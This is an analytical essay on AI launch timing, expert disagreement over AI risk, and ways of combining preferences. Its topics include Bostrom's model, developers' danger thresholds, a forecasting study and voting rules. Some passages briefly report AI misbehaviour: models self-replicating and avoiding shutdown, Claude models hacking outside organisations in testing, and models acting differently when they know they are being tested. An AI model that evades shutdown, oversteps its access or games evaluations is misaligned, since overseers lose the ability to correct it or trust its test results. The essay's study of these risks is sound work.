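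A forecast about medicine therefore matters far more here than the choice between γ = 2 and γ = 3. It can also reverse the effect of giving the future more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, a planner with γ = 2 who gives the future more weight lowers her limit from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what she values. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises her limit from 30% to 91%, because she now counts the longer lives of all later generations and, with a fixed birth rate, more people are alive at any time.

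### Bostrom's surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Ageing, disease and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day, so people would also die during a delay.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

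(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The threshold depends heavily on the medical forecast. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The calculation also assumes that people should maximise their expected years of life. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. When he allows for this reluctance in a later version, the planner waits somewhat longer.

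Most of the paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. In the basic model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people value a year of life the further away it is. The next table shows the formula's results for a starting risk of 50%.

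| Yearly reduction in risk | Wait with no discounting | Wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 29 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The discount rate hardly matters unless safety work makes slow progress, in which case it determines when to launch. Someone who doesn't discount then launches at once, because a year's wait removes too little risk to make up for the deaths during that year. Someone who discounts at 3% waits 29 years, because she cares less about the distant centuries she might gain and more about the next few decades, which she could lose by launching early. But if she also expects each year after a successful launch to be twice as good as a year now, she should launch immediately under Bostrom's extended formula.

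Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work progresses steadily. He expects it to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, and to slow down again after they have solved the easier problems. Under many of his settings, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the planner does better by adjusting the launch date to the results than by fixing it in advance. She launches sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

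### Why the old and the young want different dates

The formula uses an average death rate, but people's rates differ. Suppose the starting risk is 50%, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and nobody discounts the future. A woman who can expect ten more years does best if the launch comes in about four months. Her granddaughter, who can expect sixty, does best if it comes in nearly thirteen years. Their interests differ because their life expectancies do, so better evidence about the AI would not reconcile them.

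Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer earlier dates. They have less to lose, and some of them cannot wait for better odds. He is describing their interests, which may differ from what they say they want. A grandmother, for example, may prefer to wait for her granddaughter's sake. He leaves aside who would receive most of the benefits, but a poor person has less reason to hurry if the new treatments will go mainly to the rich.

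A planner has to decide how to weigh these interests against each other. Prioritarian moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this usually favours an earlier launch, but the result depends on who counts as worse off. Some people think that dying before about seventy is a misfortune, while living much longer adds little. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", the young have the most to lose, and the best launch date becomes significantly later.

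Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that extra years seem less valuable in old age because old people now tend to be ill, lonely and in pain, which superintelligence might change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This evidence weakens the claim that old people have had enough of life, but it does not show how much weight a planner should give them when their interests conflict with those of the young.

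### Existing people and possible people

All of Bostrom's 2026 results depend on what he calls the person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. The impersonal perspective also counts everyone who might live later. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) worked out what the impersonal perspective implies for a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing.

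Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years in settling other star systems. The number of lives at stake seems to favour haste: if people could one day settle those systems, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even on his most conservative estimate. But galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses only 1% of it, the same share as one extra percentage point of extinction risk.

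The two perspectives lead to very different waiting times even in an ordinary case. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, existing people do best by waiting about nine years. Someone who wants to preserve as much as possible of a billion-year future would wait nearly 170 years if humanity faced no other dangers, but about 38 years if other dangers carried a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. Her waiting time therefore depends heavily on facts about those dangers, but she cannot use those facts to decide whether to count possible people.

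Bostrom's two papers are compatible. He reached opposite recommendations mainly because he began with different people's interests. The 2003 paper already noted that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, because existing people must survive long enough to benefit.

A planner unsure which perspective is right could weight each by her credence in it, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose. But if she counts every possible life equally, the impersonal perspective involves so many lives that it will dominate even if she gives it a small credence. To prevent this, she would have to rescale the two perspectives, which brings back the problem of choosing a scale.

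### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom publishing the person-affecting analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later. He fears that policymakers will treat the results as advice, while Bostrom can always reply that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Bostrom does say in his paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He has also told critics that he would not defend the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth, but sees it as one component of a more plausible view. This is a fair defence of the research, but it also means nobody should quote the 97% threshold as the risk society ought to accept.

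Häggström also argues that the model leaves out what people want. Many people alive today care about future generations, and he expects that the average person would find it absurd to weigh a thousand-year life against a chance of human extinction. Bostrom suggests that young people's love for their parents and grandparents, which favours an earlier launch, may roughly cancel old people's love for their children and grandchildren. But this argument doesn't cover concern for people not yet born.

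Bostrom has replied to similar criticism by pointing out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on possible people in the distant future. But people who care less about future generations can still care whether there are any, and even modest concern changes the results. In the case with a nine-year wait, the risk at launch is 19%. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost twenty years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

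The model also treats death as the worst outcome, although an AI, or people who controlled one, might do worse to people than kill them. Nor does it account for how deaths are distributed. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Under the 97% threshold, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people would then be acceptable, provided the rest lived for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42 and 42 is more than 40. Many people would reject such a launch even if everyone had an equal chance of surviving.

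Häggström's last complaint is that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. This complaint would apply even if the model were right about everyone's interests, because it concerns the authority claim.

### What newer models add

Growiec and Prettner allow for the possibility that an AI system takes control with good goals but becomes dangerous later. They find that a planner with γ above 1 would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might give up the technology if she could not remove all of the risk. The promised wealth can outweigh the danger only if γ is 1 or less, and even then she would pay a lot for safety.

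They are also unusually open that a "planner" could be someone who maximises total wellbeing, average wellbeing or the consumption of the worst-off person. They warn that, with enough power, a planner who maximises the total might create an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, while one who maximises the average might keep the population small. They also doubt that a planner will make the decision. A few political leaders and company executives probably will, and the authors think such people are unusually willing to take existential risks.

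*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competing developers instead of a single planner. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare launches only when the expected benefit to all exceeds the expected harm from catastrophe. In a race, developers who worry most about extinction and distrust their rivals' safety work have the strongest incentive to go fast, even if their own safety research is inadequate. A developer could therefore agree with Bostrom about the best launch date for humanity and still launch earlier.

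*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) considers such models indispensable, but objects that a goal expressed only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves out much of what would make life good after advanced AI. Jones's first model, for example, gives the same score to a world where people are rich and free and a world where they are rich but have lost all say over their own affairs. A modeller could add a term for freedom, but she would then have to decide how much consumption freedom is worth, and she could not find that out by measuring the AI.

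### Using the models to make a decision

A minister could still learn a lot from these models. If she were confident that AI would raise growth to 10% a year but carry a yearly extinction risk above 1.67%, then under Jones's first model she should not run it at any value of γ in his table. She could then ask whether the AI would also lengthen lives, which could change the answer under his second model. If safety work were halving the risk every year, she could leave the discount rate out of her argument with colleagues who share Bostrom's perspective. If two of her advisers disagreed about a launch date, she could ask each to fill in the same list of assumptions, to see how much of their disagreement was about facts.

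She cannot use the models to decide whether to count possible people, whose interests should come first when the old and the young want different dates, or whether individuals' attitudes to risk should govern a risk to humanity. She can find arguments on all of these questions, some better than others, but she has to answer them before she can get a number from the model. The number also depends on the assumption that she controls the date, and Bostrom stresses that nobody fully does. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development to less careful countries, and expects that much of the relevant context will become clear only as events unfold. He writes that policymakers will have to make "continuing judgment calls".

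## Facts and values in expert disagreement about AI

A minister who uses Jones's or Bostrom's model has to enter an estimate of the danger from AI, and well-informed people's estimates differ more than a hundredfold. If they differ only because evidence is scarce, research could eventually end much of the public dispute. But an adviser who tells a government that a system is safe has also decided how much evidence is enough, and that decision depends partly on her values.

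### How sure is sure enough

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists have to make value judgements because of this risk. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

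Others had already argued that science involves values, because scientists choose which problems to study and have biases like everyone else. Rudner found these arguments weak, since a critic can reply that such choices and biases are not part of scientific method. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses, however, is part of that method. When statisticians choose a 5% significance level, they accept a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting a hypothesis if it is true. Rudner wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had thought about the question in those terms.

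Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to the earlier research stages of choosing a method, characterising the data and interpreting the results. Her examples come from studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists had to say which slides of rat livers showed tumours, and some slides were borderline. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides as tumours is more likely to exaggerate the danger, and one who doesn't is more likely to miss it.

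People who test AI models face similar choices. Suppose a tester asks a model to help with a cyberattack, and it gives an incomplete answer that a skilled attacker could still use. She has to decide whether this counts as a success for the model. If there are many such answers, how she counts them will change the measured success rate before anyone estimates the probability of harm.

### A threshold for restricting a system

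A short calculation shows how the costs of error determine how much evidence is enough. Suppose specialists tell a minister that a new system is dangerous with probability p, and she must either restrict it or allow its release. If she restricts a safe system, the false alarm costs society A, for example in delayed treatments. If she releases a dangerous one, the missed danger costs society B. Then

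expected cost of restricting = (1 − p) × A

expected cost of releasing = p × B

She should restrict when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A. Adding p × A to both sides gives p × (A + B) > A, so she should restrict when

p > A / (A + B)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed danger is relative to a false alarm. If a missed danger is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

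Suppose two experts study the same test results and both conclude that the probability of danger is 5%. One thinks a missed danger would be 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so she recommends release. The other thinks it would be 99 times as bad, so he recommends restriction. Neither has misread the evidence, and discussing it further would not bring them closer to agreement.

Their difference in values leads to different recommendations only while the estimate stays between 1% and 10%. If tests lower it to 0.5%, both will recommend release, and if tests raise it to 15%, both will recommend restriction. Evidence can therefore end a dispute about what to do without changing anyone's values. Similarly, doubling the yearly danger in Jones's model made all three planners refuse to run the AI.

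The sizes of A and B also depend partly on facts. An expert may put B higher because she expects more victims, or A higher because she expects the system to speed up medical research. The rule also assumes that a restriction prevents the whole harm. If it would prevent only half, perhaps because a foreign developer will soon release a similar system, the second expert's threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. So two people who use different thresholds may still have the same values.

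If B includes human extinction, the threshold for taking the danger seriously can be very low. *Big bang, low bar* uses this kind of reasoning against an editorial in *Nature*, which dismissed worries about catastrophic AI as "fearmongering narratives" although some leading AI scientists share them. When the threshold is low, dismissing a danger requires great confidence, and the article argues that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to justify it. This is a good argument for investigating the danger, since an unnecessary investigation does little harm, but a weaker one for banning a technology, since an unnecessary ban may do a lot.

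Very low thresholds are a problem too, because if B is large enough, almost any imaginable danger will justify a restriction. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* discusses this problem as "Pascal's mugging", in which a mass of hypotheses with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes makes rational decisions impossible. The paper suggests that before we let such a hypothesis sway us, we should be confident of a lower bound on its probability and an upper bound on the loss, and look for other hypotheses that matter as much. A restriction might carry its own small risk of catastrophe, for instance by giving the lead to a more reckless developer. In that case A is enormous too, and the rule no longer favours caution so strongly.

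### Can experts just report probabilities?

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He thought that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let whoever has to act weigh the harm a mistake would do. One of his reasons was that this harm depends on what people use the hypothesis for. A doctor needs to be surer than a vet that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus, and a scientist who declares the batch safe has to apply a threshold that suits only one of them. If she reports a probability instead, each can apply their own threshold.

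If Jeffrey is right, the two experts should both tell the minister "5%" and leave the decision to her. Weber would have approved of this division, in which the experts supply the facts and the minister chooses the ends.

Rudner anticipated this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so has still made the same kind of decision. This reply is unconvincing as it stands, because people can be fairly confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about how confident they should be.

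Steele gives a better answer in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She concedes that Rudner's critics had a point but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. These scientists have to report their results in a particular format, and telling a government something is a public act, whatever they privately believe. Suppose an adviser's evidence fits a risk of anywhere from 2% to 8%, but the ministry's form only has boxes for "below 5%" and "5% or more". Either box may mislead the minister, so the adviser has to consider which mistake would be worse.

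Jeffrey's defenders can say that the ministry should change its form so that the adviser can report the whole range and explain how she treated the borderline cases. This will often be enough, because a minister whose threshold is 1% or 10% does not need to know where between 2% and 8% the truth lies. But a range that covers every reasonable choice of method may be very wide. If the minister's threshold falls inside it, the minister will ask for a best guess, and the adviser's own attitude to the two errors can easily affect that guess.

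Douglas concludes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that freedom from values is a bad ideal for science that informs public policy. One can accept her account of how values enter science and still want advisers to keep the influence of values small and visible. Rudner himself thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about which value judgements they were making and which others they might have made.

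### Developers' danger thresholds

Several frontier developers have published danger thresholds. Each describes a dangerous capability, and the company promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. To set a threshold, someone has to decide how much capability counts as dangerous and how sure the company must be that a model has it.

OpenAI faced the second choice in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the company said it was treating the model as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, though it lacked definitive evidence. It had not treated any earlier launch this way. In terms of the rule, OpenAI considered unnecessary safeguards much less harmful than releasing a dangerous hacking tool without them. This is reasonable, but "cannot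 rule out" is a vague standard. Testers can hardly ever rule out a capability completely, so the company still has to decide which possibilities are serious enough to act on.

In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model could give a well-funded group significant help and still fall short of that threshold. But the judgement leaves unclear whether Anthropic thought the model very unlikely to have crossed the threshold, or merely thought the evidence too weak to show that it had. An outsider who disagrees with Anthropic about how bad a missed crossing would be compared with a false alarm would need to know how likely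 Anthropic thought a crossing was.

The two cases involve different dangers and definitions, so they don't show that OpenAI is the more cautious company. In both cases, the developer would bear much of the loss from a false alarm, through lost sales or a lost lead, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. Suppose a missed danger is 99 times as bad for society as a false alarm. Society's threshold for restricting a system would then be a 1% probability of danger. A company that bears the full loss from a false alarm but takes only a tenth of the harm to society into account would have a threshold of about 9%. At a probability of 5%, the company would release the system and the public would want it restricted, even if they agreed about the evidence. Making the company pay for more of the harm would bring the thresholds closer together.

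### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* follows Jeffrey's division of labour. More than 100 experts wrote it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. The experts summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, but do not recommend policies.

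The threshold rule helps to explain this restraint. To recommend a restriction, the writers would have to agree on A and B as well as the evidence. The governments that back the report weigh economic growth, security and civil liberties differently, and the writers have no special authority to choose a weighting for all of them. If they did choose one, a government that disliked their recommendation might start to distrust their account of the evidence.

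The writers say that governments face an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove ineffective, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The rule treats the first error as a false alarm and the second as a missed danger.

Douglas's argument still applies to a report without recommendations. Its writers have to decide whether a worrying but preliminary result deserves a paragraph, a footnote or no mention. Including many such results may alarm readers over nothing, while omitting them may mean that readers learn of a real danger too late. With so many contributors, the report is less likely to reflect one person's attitude to these errors, although the group may still be more willing to risk one error than the other.

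### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

If most disagreement about AI risk came from ignorance of the other side's arguments, a long and careful discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute organised such a discussion in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The organisers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had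 a video call with someone from the other group, where the two tried to summarise each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The table shows the median answers to this and several related questions.

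| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

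The groups' estimates barely changed, and the discussion did not cause all of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between them.

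Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the long-term risk. Participants and organisers proposed about 250. The one that would bring the sceptical and concerned groups closest together was whether a testing organisation such as METR would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown when operating freely. For the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

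The reduction comes mostly from the possibility that testers find nothing, in which case the median concerned participant would lower her estimate from 25% to about 23%. If testers did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, but the sceptics thought this very unlikely. Several popular topics, including short-term economic growth and whether governments would require testing, made no difference to the median person in either group. Both groups thought it unlikely that at least three of five leading safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If that did not happen, the concerned participant in the median pair would raise her estimate from 30% to about 34% while the sceptic's would stay the same, so this crux would probably push the groups further apart.

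The sceptics mostly wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour before giving much weight to theoretical arguments. There have been some since 2023, including cases where Claude models hacked three outside organisations during testing. Those hacks do not by themselves show that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and nobody can infer from them what the 22 participants would say today.

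Deeper differences of outlook also seem to have mattered. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinctions that followed when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. The two groups clearly had different priors, the probabilities people assign before seeing the evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they have the same priors and common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* mentions doubts about applying this result to real disagreements, partly because people rarely begin with the same priors.

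Small changes of mind are also common when opponents work together on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a later report from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, the AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially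 underestimates progress. But even complete agreement about timing would not settle how dangerous AI is. In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants gave almost the same probability that very capable AI would arrive by 2100, but very different probabilities of catastrophe.

How much this gap matters for policy depends on what people are willing to risk. Suppose a policy would remove the whole risk of catastrophe, and both groups consider a missed catastrophe 99 times as bad as adopting the policy unnecessarily. Both would then support the policy only if they put the risk above 1%, so the median concerned participant would support it and the median sceptic would oppose it, entirely because of their different forecasts. If both consider a missed catastrophe 9,999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01% and both would support the policy. One sceptic similarly said that a 1% chance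 and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response, because both were far too high.

### Sorting disagreements into facts and values

The 2023 study could not show how much people disagree about values, because respondents answered its main question with only a probability. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for disagreement about both facts and values. They used three AI language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show, said about the risks of AI in episodes released from 2018 to March 2026.

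The models broke each guest's argument into premises and sorted these into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then looked for clashes between the optimists' premises and the pessimists'. Some clashes depend on others, so the study focused on "root" clashes, which would remain even if the speakers resolved all the others.

In the debate about existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values. Among others, the researchers compared the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

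The debate about jobs was similar, with 48% of root clashes about forecasts, 38% about causes and 7% about values. But individual disagreements can differ a lot from these overall shares. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Two of their four root clashes were about causes, including whether the gains would be widely shared. The other two were about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent government action.

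Values played a larger part in the debate about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of the clashes. Eugenia Kuyda, who develops AI companions, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubted that talking to an AI could have the value of a human relationship. He did not dispute her measurements, and more of them would not resolve his doubt. Values and definitions accounted for a larger share of the clashes in this debate than of the premises, but this part of the study was small and the difference may be due to chance.

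Koçak and colleagues conclude that experts disagree about AI risk mainly over what will happen and why. They give two replies to the objection that people often leave their values unspoken. First, they used models to try to reconstruct unspoken premises, and 42.5% of the value premises identified were unspoken. Second, they cite the Forecasting Research Institute's study, in which months of direct argument did not uncover a moral conflict. The second reply is weak because participants in that study were debating how likely a catastrophe was and had little occasion to argue about how much risk to accept.

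Sorting premises may also miss the kind of value judgement Rudner described. The study summarises LeCun's conclusion as the claim that catastrophic risks are "overstated and manageable". To call a risk manageable, someone has to decide how small it must be, but that decision may not appear in the argument as a premise about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable, yet they might disagree about whether a 1% chance of it is acceptable. An interviewer could find out by asking each of them what probability of extinction would change his mind about a policy.

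Podcast guests are also a particular group, and they mostly argue about what AI will do. A legislature deciding who should bear the burden of a delay may find more conflict over values. Still, the study gives a minister good reason to check whether her advisers disagree about facts before assuming they want different things.

### Questions science cannot answer in time

Even if most of the disagreement is about facts, research may not resolve it before governments have to act. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the American physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, introduced the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be asked of scientists but that science cannot answer. His best-known example was whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Scientists know how to design the experiment, but they would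 need about eight billion mice to be 95% confident of the result. He also discussed the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor, which engineers could measure directly only by building a thousand reactors and running them for ten thousand years.

Some questions about AI have the same structure. If a model passes all n independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, they need about three million tests with no failures. Even if all 141,000 of the runs that Anthropic's staff reviewed had been free of failures, they could have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 47,000. A model with hundreds of millions of users could still fail a great many times at a lower rate than that. These estimates also depend on the tests resembling real use, and a model may behave differently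 when it recognises that it is being tested.

The 22 participants debated an even harder question, which was how likely AI is to destroy humanity this century. Nobody can rerun the century many times to count how often that happens, and experience will settle the question too late for anyone to use the answer. Researchers can test some of the claims involved, such as whether models try to avoid shutdown, but someone has to combine the results into one probability, and people with different priors will combine them differently.

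Some unanswered questions become answerable later, however. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn faster once they can study a finished system, and better tools for examining how models work could replace some of the millions of tests. Whether a question belongs in Weinberg's category therefore depends on the deadline. A question that science cannot answer before a launch in March may be an ordinary technical question by the following year, so a government has some reason to delay the launch if the missing evidence is likely to arrive.

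When nobody can establish how dangerous an AI system is, the policy can depend on where the government places the burden of proof. A government that allows every system not proved dangerous will allow systems whose danger nobody can measure, while one that demands proof of safety will forbid them. Neither rule follows from the evidence, and the choice between them depends on how a society weighs false alarms against missed dangers. Weinberg thought that scientists should say clearly where their science ends, and that the public should have a part in the debate beyond that point. A government can also take a middle course, such as releasing a system to a small number of users first and watching what happens. This produces evidence that no laboratory could supply, but it exposes some people to the danger before anyone knows how large it is.

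## Combining people's values by voting rule or algorithm

Even when advisers agree on every fact, the people they serve may want different things. One proposal is to treat this as a technical problem too, by collecting everyone's preferences and calculating a decision from them. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine preferences into one decision, helps show how much such a calculation can settle.

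### A vote on continue, slow and stop

Suppose a parliament with three parties of equal size must decide whether AI companies should continue at their current pace, slow down or stop.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Continue | Slow | Stop |
| Safety | Slow | Stop | Continue |
| Halt | Stop | Continue | Slow |

The Halt party ranks Slow last because it thinks a slowdown would let less careful developers take the lead and would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

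Two of the three parties prefer Continue to Slow, two prefer Slow to Stop, and two prefer Stop to Continue. Whichever option the parliament chooses, two-thirds of its members would prefer another. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who discovered that majority preferences can be circular even when each voter's preferences are consistent.

Now suppose the Speaker puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third.

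- If Continue faces Slow first, Continue wins and then loses to Stop.
- If Slow faces Stop first, Slow wins and then loses to Continue.
- If Stop faces Continue first, Stop wins and then loses to Slow.

The option that the Speaker holds back always wins, so she can get any result she likes. Members might anticipate this. When Continue faces Slow first, for example, the Growth party can foresee that Continue would then lose to Stop, so it does better to vote for Slow. But even if every party looks ahead, the order still decides the result. Slow now wins under the first order, Stop under the second and Continue under the third, so the Speaker can still get the result she wants by picking a different order. Collecting more information about the members' rankings would not help, because everyone already knows them.

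A fixed rule would take this power away from the Speaker, but the result would then depend on the rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, shown here with its three options relabelled.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Continue | Slow | Stop |
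| 4 | Continue | Stop | Slow |
| 9 | Slow | Stop | Continue |
| 4 | Stop | Continue | Slow |
| 2 | Stop | Slow | Continue |

Three voting rules, all with serious defenders, produce different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Stop wins with 25 points, against 24 for Slow and 20 for Continue. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is Stop, and transfers its votes to those voters' second choices, so Continue beats Slow by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time and, if the majorities form a cycle, ignores the narrowest majority. Here the narrowest is Continue's majority over Slow, so Slow wins.

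### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer rule would not remove the difficulty. Suppose a group with a fixed number of members has at least three options, and wants a rule that turns the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. Arrow asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
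- The group's ranking covers every pair of options and is consistent, so if Continue is above Slow and Slow is above Stop, Continue is above Stop.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences become the group's whatever the others want.

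No rule meets all the conditions. Majority voting on pairs can violate consistency, as it did in the parliament example. The Borda count violates the condition about third options. It puts Stop above Slow in the 23-voter example, but if Continue dropped out, Slow would beat Stop by 13 to 10, although nobody had changed their mind. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) shows that a rule which gives up only consistency can produce a cycle running through every option, which leaves the group with no ranking at all.

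Arrow's theorem leaves room for meaningful collective decisions, because on many sets of ballots every sensible rule picks the same winner. Some rules are also better than others, since a rule that sometimes lets a third option change the result is still much better than a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson, which is to relax the condition about third options. This seems acceptable, because where a voter ranks a third option may be evidence of how strongly she feels about the other two. The theorem also does not apply to a choice between two options. A simple majority vote then treats all voters and both options equally and cannot produce a cycle, but someone must already have cut the list to two.

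The theorem covers only rules that use rankings. If members instead rated each option from 0 to 10, the parliament could add up the ratings, but it would have to assume that one member's 8 means the same as another's. The minister faced the same problem of scale when she compared moral theories. Members could also exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people would honestly rate a chatbot's answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. By reporting 0 instead of 3, the first rater pulls the average down to 4, which is closer to what she thinks the answer deserves. The median would be 6 whatever she reported.

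### Do views on the pace of AI lie along one line?

Cycles disappear if the options lie along a line and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every alternative. If someone proposes a point to the left of it, a majority made up of the median voter and everyone to her right will vote against the proposal. The same reasoning applies to a point to the right.

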